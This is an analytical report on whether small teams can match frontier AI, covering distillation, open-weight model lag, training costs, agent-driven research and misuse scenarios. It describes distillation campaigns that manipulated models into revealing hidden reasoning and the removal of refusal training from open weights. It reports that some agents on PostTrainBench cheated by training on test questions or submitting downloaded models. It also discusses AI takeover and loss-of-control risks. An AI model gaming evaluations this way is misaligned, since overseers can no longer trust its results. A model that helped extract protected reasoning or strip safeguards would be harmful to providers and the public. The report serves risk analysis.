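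But plain imitation can make a student worse at other tasks. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports results for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and teachers with 8 billion. Imitation recovered 99.3% of the teachers' performance on a set of agent tasks, but the student lost 14.8 points on tests outside that set. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3% but lost only 3.3 points. Without the fourth step, imitation would have looked like the better method.

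### How far behind open models are

A small team can get part of a strong model's ability through distillation, or the whole model if its weights are open. The strongest open-weights model as of December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available to customers on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

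*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day on which a closed model on public sale had reached the open model's score. K3.1 Pro scores 337 on an index that combines many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The best closed model scored 368 by then. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

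Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own security evaluations for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared scores on 17 tests, eight of which had private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more estimates.

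| What was measured | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index, on the day K3.1 Pro's weights came out | Raschka | 64 days |
| Broad index, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Another broad index, average for early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, two earlier open models | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
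| Tests with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

Part of the disagreement is due to timing. Barry's figure is a week older than K3.1 Pro, and the best open model in it was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The private tests also suggest that open models' developers tune them to well-known public tests, which makes the gap look smaller on the broad indices than it is. A test also stops showing a gap once every model passes it, so SemiAnalysis compares each generation of models on the tests of its own time.

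Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. This could make open models look further behind in cybersecurity than in other areas from now on, but it can't explain Barry's result, which came earlier.

All these measures compare open models only with models on sale, but the lag is still short enough to matter for September's AGI claims. K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. If Astra was AGI, as Brockman suggested, then by this one index so was K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download nine weeks later.

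### What it costs to run one

K3.1 Pro is free to download but expensive to run. Its predecessor, built on the same base, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Loading a model that size, with some room left to work, takes five machines, each with eight H100 chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. At $3 an hour per chip, that costs $120 an hour, or about $1.05 million a year. Storing each parameter in half a byte usually lowers quality to some degree, but it reduces the requirement to three machines and the cost to $630,000 a year.

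For a small team, paying Moonshot to run the model is far cheaper than hosting it. Willison gives Moonshot's prices as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. For the $120 that five machines cost each hour, a customer could buy 12 million written tokens. To match that, the machines would have to write more than 3,300 tokens a second constantly, which a company with thousands of users might manage but a lone researcher wouldn't. The main reasons for a small team to host the model are privacy, independence from a provider who could cut off access, and freedom to change the weights.

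Changing an open model is the expensive part. Ordinary training needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores the pending adjustments and some running averages as well as the parameters themselves. For K3.1 Pro that comes to 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 H100s, which rent for about $40,000 a day. Cheaper methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, but they still have to hold the whole model in memory. So someone with a few thousand dollars will mostly modify models the size of s1, and will be further behind the frontier than Raschka's 93 days.

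### Did the Chinese laboratories copy?

American companies and agencies attribute the short lag to distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy.

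Sixteen million exchanges is enough to matter, since DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn ordinary small models into good reasoners. The exchanges wouldn't have cost much either. If each averages 2,000 tokens, the total is 32 billion tokens, or $640,000 at Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens.

The agencies' stronger claim is harder to believe, partly because their document is careless. It says that DeepSeek used American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but both American models still came out after the period they give. They also list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free, among Moonshot's teacher models.

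They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Raschka, Fable 5 went on sale around 9 June and K3 came out in July. Moonshot could have used this data at the end of K3's training, when a few good examples can make a large difference, but it must have done most of the training for the 2.8-trillion-parameter model before Fable 5 was available.

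OpenAI made the latest accusation on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI hides its commercial models' detailed reasoning and shows customers a summary. The company said that since early July a group of accounts had been manipulating the models into revealing the hidden reasoning. It linked some of the accounts to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

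The hidden reasoning is valuable to anyone copying a model. In November OpenAI described an experiment that trained some student models on the exact reasoning and others on the summaries. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that both groups started from the same base model, and that those trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it is asking Congress to act against distillation, but s1 and the students of R1 make it easy to believe.

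Moonshot replied that K3's gains came mainly from its own architecture, 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even though Anthropic had strengthened its defences, which he considers a plain counterexample to the theory that Chinese models depend on copying. DeepSeek had earlier said it didn't deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its training data contained some.

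K3.1 Pro would be a better counterexample if OpenAI's defences against distillation had worked while Moonshot was finishing the model. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, then the company's best model on sale, succeeded 54% of the time. The rate fell to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

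In Chinese technical reports, "distillation" often means something innocent, such as a developer combining several of its own specialist models. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the models built this way, and Ma's group did much the same.

Specialists haven't settled whether distillation explains the gap. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discussed the question in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026). In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert has suggested that the lag could persist whatever its cause, because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible and open models then have to catch up again.

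Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies months of work on the last stage of training, and I doubt it did much more. Nobody can get a base model by asking another model questions. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while the agencies say all six companies together extracted billions. To measure the effect, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the copied data. Without that experiment, there is a weaker test: if OpenAI's new defences and those of its rivals hold, and open models are still only three months behind at the end of 2027, distillation can't have been the core of the strategy.

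None of these companies is a small team. Moonshot paid to train K3 and then gave the model away. Small teams depend on the company to keep training models and releasing them openly.

### Students that beat their teachers

Copying requires an existing model, so all this evidence is about teams that follow or modify the work of others. In the three-token example, the classic distillation loss reached its minimum of 0.80 when the student's predictions matched the teacher's, including its mistakes. If the student's predictions were more accurate than the teacher's, training would push them back towards the teacher's error.

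But few people use that loss alone, and a student can overtake its teacher when the training has another source of information. The simplest source is a program that checks answers. If a teacher solves a problem one time in ten and the program keeps only the correct solutions, a student trained on those may solve it far more often. With reinforcement learning, the student can also find solutions that the teacher never produced. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players from 30 million positions in their games, then improved by playing against itself. The improved network won 80% of its games against the earlier one, and the full program beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

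The 2026 work on several teachers contains a milder case. Ma's group applied their method to a model with 309 billion parameters, and the student beat its specialists on five of seven tests, though only by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The specialists were copies of the student with extra reinforcement learning, so no stronger model was involved. In a second round on the smaller model, the group trained new specialists from the improved student, and these did slightly better than the first. Each time, the new ability came from reinforcement learning, and distillation combined it in one model.

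This is the most plausible way for a small team to take the lead. It could start from K3.1 Pro, or distil a strong closed model into a smaller open one, and spend its whole budget on improving that model. The improvement needn't be too expensive, to judge by the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1's reinforcement learning. In a field where a computer can check the answers, such as chip layout or a branch of mathematics, a few people with an unusual training idea could well produce the best model in the world for a while.

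To build AGI, a lone researcher or small team would need good feedback on most kinds of intellectual work, much of which no program can check. They would also be competing with the teacher model's owner, who had access to it first and can run the same kind of training on a better model with far more chips.

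## Open training software and AI agents in place of staff

A team can skip most of the work of building a model by improving an open one, but not if it has a new kind of algorithm that no open model uses. The large laboratories employ hundreds of people for this work. According to the labour premise, little of it remains once somebody has the right ideas. Free software took over parts of it years ago, and AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and act on the results, now do much of the rest.

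### The jobs in a training team

| Job | Available free | What agents do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Web text, public code, filtered collections | Write filters, test mixtures | Deciding what the model should be good at |
| Architecture | Published designs with working code | Try variants on small models | Choosing which variants deserve a larger test |
| Cluster software | PyTorch, JAX and programs that split a model across chips | Write, adapt and speed up this code | Getting the chips, stopping a bad run |
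| Experiments | Training scripts and standard tests | Run hundreds in a row | Choosing the questions, deciding which results to trust |
| Fault-finding | Guides and public records of past runs | Read logs, suggest causes, write fixes | Noticing that a plausible result is wrong |

Text for pretraining is easy to get. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gives away FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of filtered web text. DeepSeek trained V3 on about as many tokens. Post-training data is scarcer, especially answers that experts have graded, and the companies that pay for it mostly keep it private.

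The software that coordinates a cluster of chips is harder to write than the model. Training a model with 500 billion parameters takes about 8 terabytes of memory, so at least a hundred Nvidia H100 chips must each hold part of the model and constantly exchange results. Nvidia gives away a program that handles this, Megatron-LM, partly because it helps sell chips.

Faults are often the worst part, because many produce no error message. Hugging Face's free guide, *The Smol Training Playbook*, describes one from the training of SmolLM3, the company's 3-billion-parameter model. The team had processed a trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens before it realised that the model was doing worse than an older, smaller one had at the same stage. The bug was that chips holding different slices of the same layer had all started from identical random numbers. The team fixed it and started again, but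 had lost about $75,000 of computing at $3 per GPU-hour. Experiments and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours in all, compared with 276,480 for the final run.

*Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a subtler bug. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router scores the experts and picks some of them for each token. The program then divides each chosen expert's score by the sum of the chosen scores. If only one expert is chosen, the result is always 1, so the router gets almost no training signal and stays as random as it began. Training with two experts per token fixes this, even if the finished model will use only one. An agent can write the faulty version in minutes, and because the model still learns something, the bug can go unnoticed unless someone suspects that the model should be learning more.

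### Mirendil-Base

The best evidence for the labour premise comes from Mirendil, a San Francisco startup. Its October 2026 report, "Pretraining at Scale Without a Pretraining Team", describes a coding model that one researcher trained from scratch in three and a half months. The model, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 and 500 billion parameters. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) puts the computing cost at under $10 million, which covers the use of AI agents, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final run.

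To make the task harder, Mirendil barred the researcher from using an existing pretraining framework or inheriting any code, according to 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026). The agents built the cluster software, the model, the training algorithm and the data pipeline on general libraries such as PyTorch, using popular open projects as examples. They wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed most of the failures. The researcher decided what to try and which results to believe, and stepped in when necessary.

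All the data were public, mainly open-source code, web pages and published datasets. Mirendil says it bought no data, used no synthetic text and did no distillation. Some of the code that people post online now comes from AI models, so the data probably included a little of their output. Mirendil-Base was the company's first model, so the agents that did most of the work of building it presumably ran on models that larger laboratories had already paid to develop.

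At $3 an hour per H100, ten million dollars buys at most 5×10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4. The final run must have used less, because the same budget also paid for the experiments and the agents.

### What the code scores measure

Mirendil tested the model on seven code repositories that their authors had published after its training ended. The score is the average number of bits the model needs per byte of text:

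bits per byte = −(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *p*

where *n* is the number of bytes and *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct token. Lower is better. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) lists the results. The third column converts them into the probability that a model would give to a typical 40-byte line of code.

| Model | Bits per byte | Probability of a 40-byte line | Post-trained? |
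|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | 1 in 210 | Yes |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | 1 in 470 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | 1 in 820 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | 1 in 840 | No |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | 1 in 940 | No |

Second place is a remarkable result for one person, but the comparison favors Mirendil-Base. Post-training usually makes a model worse at raw prediction, so Kimi K3's base would probably score even better than 0.193, and the lead over GLM-5.3 may only reflect that model's post-training. Mirendil-Base beats the two other base models by 9 and 10%, but their developers trained them on all kinds of text, whereas Mirendil built its model for code.

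The gap to Kimi K3 is also larger than it looks. If Kaplan's scaling law applied here, closing the gap by increasing compute alone would take about 16 times as much compute. This is only a rough estimate because the law describes general text, not code.

A base model isn't yet a useful assistant, because it continues whatever text it gets. Given a bug report, it may write a second bug report. The score also averages over every byte, and most bytes in a program are easy to guess, such as closing brackets and names that have already appeared. A model can therefore score well and still get a character wrong that makes the program fail. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild software from the compiled program and its documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 95% of the checks on 70.5% of tasks, but EconoTimes reports that it fully solved only 18.5%. Even a perfect score on code prediction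 wouldn't be evidence of AGI, because the test doesn't cover law, medicine or running a business.

In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) tries to make prediction scores more relevant by counting only the commands and edits that a coding agent writes while it works. He trained small models from scratch on records of such work and gave them 91 real software problems. A model with 22.8 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary, solved 3, and one with 905 million solved 34. So a model can learn a practical skill by predicting records of that skill in use. Coding agents had produced the records, so the small models were still learning from stronger ones, although Chai describes this as training without a teacher.

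Mirendil has since post-trained its model into Fern, which accepts up to 10 million tokens at once. That capacity is little evidence of how well Fern works, and no independent evaluation of either model appears to be public. Mirendil is also training two larger models. In October, the one with up to 2 trillion parameters was about 80% finished, and the one with up to 10 trillion was about 19% finished.

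### Twenty people and $1.2 billion

One person did the work, but with resources beyond a private individual's. Mirendil raised $200 million in its seed round and another $1 billion in its Series A, which it announced on 12 November (Mirendil, 2026). The total would pay for at least 120 projects like Mirendil-Base.

The researcher wasn't a typical programmer either. Mirendil has about 20 staff, who all came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Behnam Neyshabur, the chief executive, co-led an Anthropic team that wanted to build an AI scientist, and his co-founder Harsh Mehta started an effort there to automate AI research. Someone training a model in Mirendil's office could ask some of the world's best-qualified people for help. 凤凰网 concludes that the barrier has hardly come down for ordinary people, which seems right for now.

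Still, the agents do save labour. Thirty engineers at $500,000 a year each would cost about $4.4 million over three and a half months, and few startups could hire thirty people who know how to do this. The cost of the agents isn't public, but another project gives a rough idea of it. In September the research organisation Resolution had agents translate a famous 1964 theorem in geometry, with later versions of it, into about 600,000 lines of Lean, which would have taken human experts years. The main stage took a week and an estimated $135,000 in tokens, and a researcher intervened about 30 times.

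Mirendil's result therefore supports a limited version of the labour premise. An expert with several million dollars can now build a large model of a known kind almost alone. The agents had learned from years of published work on Transformers and had open projects to imitate. They would have no such work or projects to draw on for a brain-like algorithm, though they could still write the code and run the experiments.

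### Models for $200 and $1,000

The 2.7-billion-parameter model with the router cost $200 to train, using one GPU at a time. Its size is impressive for the money, but it is badly undertrained. It was trained on 5.4 billion tokens, or two per parameter, while DeepMind recommended about twenty per parameter in 2022.

Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, did considerably better. His model scored 0.384 on the tests Karpathy uses for nanochat, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2. He wrote the software in the evenings, debugged it on a gaming card and trained the model on eight B200 chips rented for 43 hours. He paid about $2.90 an hour per chip, but at the late-2026 median price the same run would cost nearly $1,900.

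In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program in which an agent takes over his routine of five-minute trials and keeps each change that lowers the loss. He left a version running for about two days, and it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. One of them added a multiplier whose absence had left the model's attention too spread out. The changes also worked on a model twice as deep, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. An 11% gain is good, given that Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand for months. But the agent was mostly correcting settings and oversights, and it could measure after five minutes whether each change had worked.

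Agents do worse when they have to plan a whole training process. *ImportAI 449* discusses PostTrainBench, which gives an agent a small base model, one H100 and ten hours to raise the model's score on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6, about six months later, averaged 23.2%. Versions post-trained by the base models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded. These results are from early 2026, and current agents would surely score higher. Cheating is a more lasting problem than low scores for a lone researcher, who has nobody else to check the work.

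With more money, small groups can train large models. Marin, an open project based at Stanford, publishes its code, data and failed experiments. Before training a 129-billion-parameter model, the team announced that its loss would be 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). A good forecast is a practical substitute for experienced staff, because a run whose loss drifts above the predicted curve probably has a bug.

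Magic, a startup that builds coding models, makes the boldest claim about efficiency. It says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for $500,000, and that it then spent about $4 million on a run that beat every public open base model at predicting text. If that is true, one company has made years' worth of ordinary progress in training methods. But the result is the company's own and concerns prediction, like Mirendil's. Magic also has substantial resources. In 2024 it described itself as 23 people with 8,000 H100s, which would rent for about $210 million a year.

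### Training over the internet

People who can't afford a cluster could in principle pool the chips they have, but communication between the machines is the obstacle. In ordinary training, the machines combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, that means sending 144 gigabytes, which takes about a second inside a data centre and more than three hours over a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second.

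DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, lets machines train a model together while communicating far less often. Each machine trains alone for dozens or hundreds of steps, then sends only the total change in its weights. The system averages these changes, and the machines resume training from the result. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents.

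Covenant-72B was the largest training run of this kind when it came out in March 2026. It trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave without permission. Participants sent only the largest changes to the model, heavily compressed, so each round took about twenty minutes of calculation and a little over a minute of communication, leaving the chips idle only about 5% of the time. The finished model was roughly as good as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023.

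So the internet is no longer too slow for training on pooled chips. About twenty participants took part at any one time, each with eight B200s rather than a hobbyist's gaming cards. Eight B200s rent for around $1,050 a day at the median price. Together the participants had about 160 chips, compared with more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Pooling spreads the total bill over more people but doesn't change it.

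| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $200 model | 2.7 billion | Under 9×10^19 | $200 |
| Vergnes | 3.8 billion | 1.5×10^21 | $998 |
| Marin | 129 billion | 10^23 | About $200,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 | About $950,000 |
| Magic's larger run | Undisclosed | About 1.6×10^24 | $4 million |
| Mirendil-Base | 100–500 billion | At most 5×10^24 | Under $10 million, with experiments |
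| GPT-6 Astra, if training took three months | Undisclosed | About 7×10^26 | About $1.2 billion |

The costs for Marin and Covenant-72B assume H100s at $3 an hour, and the figures for Astra are very rough. By these numbers, Astra took at least 140 times as much compute as Mirendil-Base.

### Who gains more from agents?

Agents help most where people were the bottleneck. Suppose that a fraction *s* of a project's time goes on work that agents can do, and that they do it *k* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

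1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If a lone researcher spends 90% of the time writing and fixing code, and agents do that ten times as fast, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. If a large laboratory already has plenty of programmers and spends half its time waiting for experiments, the same agents make it only 1.8 times as fast. These fractions are invented, but agents probably do speed up a small team more, until code is no longer what holds it back. After that, the researcher also has to wait for experiments, and has far fewer chips to run them on.

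The best evidence from inside a large laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. So without that help, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

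The speed-up estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI has always improved fastest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation is indeed naive, because the trend is so short and uncertain. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, so the possibility of recursive self-improvement within a year deserves attention.

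In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate their contribution.

Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October figures are still a reason for caution about Mirendil's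 99%, because agents can write nearly all of the code without making the research much faster.

The large laboratories also have stronger agents than outsiders can rent. Mirendil hopes to narrow the gap by selling Lor, a platform that runs hundreds of agents for days at a time. The trial version is free to those Mirendil invites, but customers will still have to pay for the chips that run the agents' experiments.

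However, faster research could shorten a small team's wait. Excluding the effect of cheaper chips, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 1.75-fold a year. If agents doubled the pace of that progress while chips improved as before, the total cost would fall about 4.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. A team with $1 million would then wait 4.7 years instead of 7.5 to match today's billion-dollar model. But the team would need access to the new methods, which developers may keep secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

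## Which small-team dangers are plausible

A small team could do serious harm in at least five ways, only one of which requires the full small-team scenario. In the table, "warning" means the time between when outsiders learn that a dangerous ability exists and when a small team can use it.

| Case | What must be true | What outsiders could see beforehand | Warning | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
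| First builder: creates AGI from a new idea | A cheap route to AGI exists, and a few people find it before anyone else | Perhaps early papers and toy models | None to about two years | All four |
| Follower: trains its own version of an existing ability | Costs fall far enough, and the methods become public | The original, on sale for years | Years | Compute and labour, at later prices |
| Modifier: alters an open model | A large developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model | The original model, then the release | Months | None |
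| Thief: obtains a stolen model | Somebody gets the weights out of a laboratory, and the thief can run them | Nothing, unless the laboratory notices and tells people | Possibly none | None |
| Customer: misuses a public service | The provider's safeguards fail | The provider can see the requests | None after launch, but the provider can cut off access | None |

The first builder is the hardest to detect in advance. A government that tracked every giant data centre would see nothing unusual, and even if the early work is public, an outsider would have to pick it out from thousands of similar papers. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, writes that almost everyone he can think of who is looking for a new kind of AI describes the work in words that sound like safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks they are mostly sincere but mistaken. He also expects nobody to use the new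 kind of AI, even inside the team, before it is powerful enough to take over.

People get much more warning when a small team follows a large laboratory, because the original model has been on sale for years by the time the team can afford to train an equal. Narrow systems can be exceptions. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which would cost around $200 today. A small team could therefore train a dangerous specialised model before any large laboratory had encountered the danger.

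People who want to modify a model have to wait for its developer to release the weights, but the wait can be short. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after putting the model on sale. AISI warns that once a model's weights are public, anyone who has them can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

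Pilz and colleagues expect model thieves to be competitors, states or major terrorist groups. A lone researcher is more likely to receive a leaked model than to steal one. Thieves could also take a model before it goes on sale, and they would then learn what it can do before the public does.

Customers are the largest group and the easiest to monitor, but the monitoring is imperfect. The distillation campaigns against Claude had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts by the time Anthropic reported the campaigns.

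### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for worrying about people nobody is watching in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), starting with the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery.

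In Bostrom's story, Szilard can't keep the secret, because to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he would have to explain the danger, which would spread the idea. Banning nuclear physics would make physicists wonder why, and some would work it out. Governments could try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but by then extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. Bostrom writes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

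He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes in at least one of three respects:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
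2. No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when the stakes are highest.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

A technology can be a black ball by being very easy to use or very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend a year making a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

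Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The general remedy he describes for easy nukes is constant surveillance of everybody. He calculates that at $140 a person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges that it could make tyranny permanent, and he doesn't say whether it would be worth it.

### Is AGI an easy nuke?

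Suppose *N* groups are able to build a devastating technology, and each has a probability *p* of using it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors to be able to train his kind of AGI once the method is known. If 30,000 actors could train it and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it for mass destruction, the chance that at least one would do so is about 3%. If all eight billion people could train it, about 8,000 would use it that way, and disaster would be practically certain. If malice is the only worry, Byrnes's AGI is therefore much safer than a bomb that anyone could make at home.

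An AGI could also do terrible damage that its builder never wanted. If each of the 30,000 actors had a one in 10,000 chance of losing control of a devastating system, the chance of at least one disaster would be 95%. Most groups' caution gives limited protection, because the least cautious group decides for everyone. If 20 well-meaning groups each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe to run, the chance that at least one would run it would be 64%. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. Real groups read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower.

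AGI resembles easy nukes only if it is cheap to build, hard to control and so capable that a single system can devastate the world. Byrnes believes it will be all three. If AGI is instead something like GPT-6 Astra, which takes an enormous training run and does roughly what skilled people do, one copy in the wrong hands would be bad, but more like adding one skilled criminal to the many the world already has.

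In Bostrom's own example of a dangerous AI race, the leading developer of superintelligence has to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor. Surveillance of private individuals would not change that choice.

### Defence and scale

Defenders also have AI, and it is usually better than the attackers' AI. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their strongest models to find and fix software weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the models were equally good, a large developer could run far more copies. But they admit that this won't work everywhere. In biology, for instance, a very capable model might not find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker model had helped to create.

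Software is more favourable to defenders, but finding a flaw early doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, could write working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached users.

Another objection to the small-team danger is that running an AI at scale takes a lot of computing, however its owner obtained the AI. A copy of K3.1 Pro that writes 50 tokens a second nonstop costs about $43 a day at Moonshot's prices, not counting the text it reads. A thousand copies would cost nearly $16 million a year. Somebody with $418,000, the yearly price of one eight-chip machine from Amazon, could keep about 26 copies running for a year, which could help a criminal a great deal but wouldn't be enough to take over a country.

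This objection is weaker when one successful attack is enough. AISI tests models on a simulated corporate network. Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt with the open model GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so $1 million would buy more than 21,000 attempts. For now, GLM-5.2 tends to get stuck about a third of the way through, and nobody is defending the simulated network, so real networks should be harder to break into.

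The computing objection is also weak against Byrnes's AGI. He expects each copy to need so little computing that the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them. A system that could found a profitable company by itself could also pay for its own chips.

### How much warning?

The length of the warning depends on two dates:

warning = lag − delay

The lag is the time between an ability first appearing in a large laboratory's model and its appearing in a model that anyone can download. The delay is how long defenders take to learn about the ability.

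Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and AISI found that it did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks. NIST, the American standards agency, also found the two models comparable on security. By these measures, GLM-5.2 was four months behind. On long attacks like the one on the simulated network, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which put it almost seven months behind.

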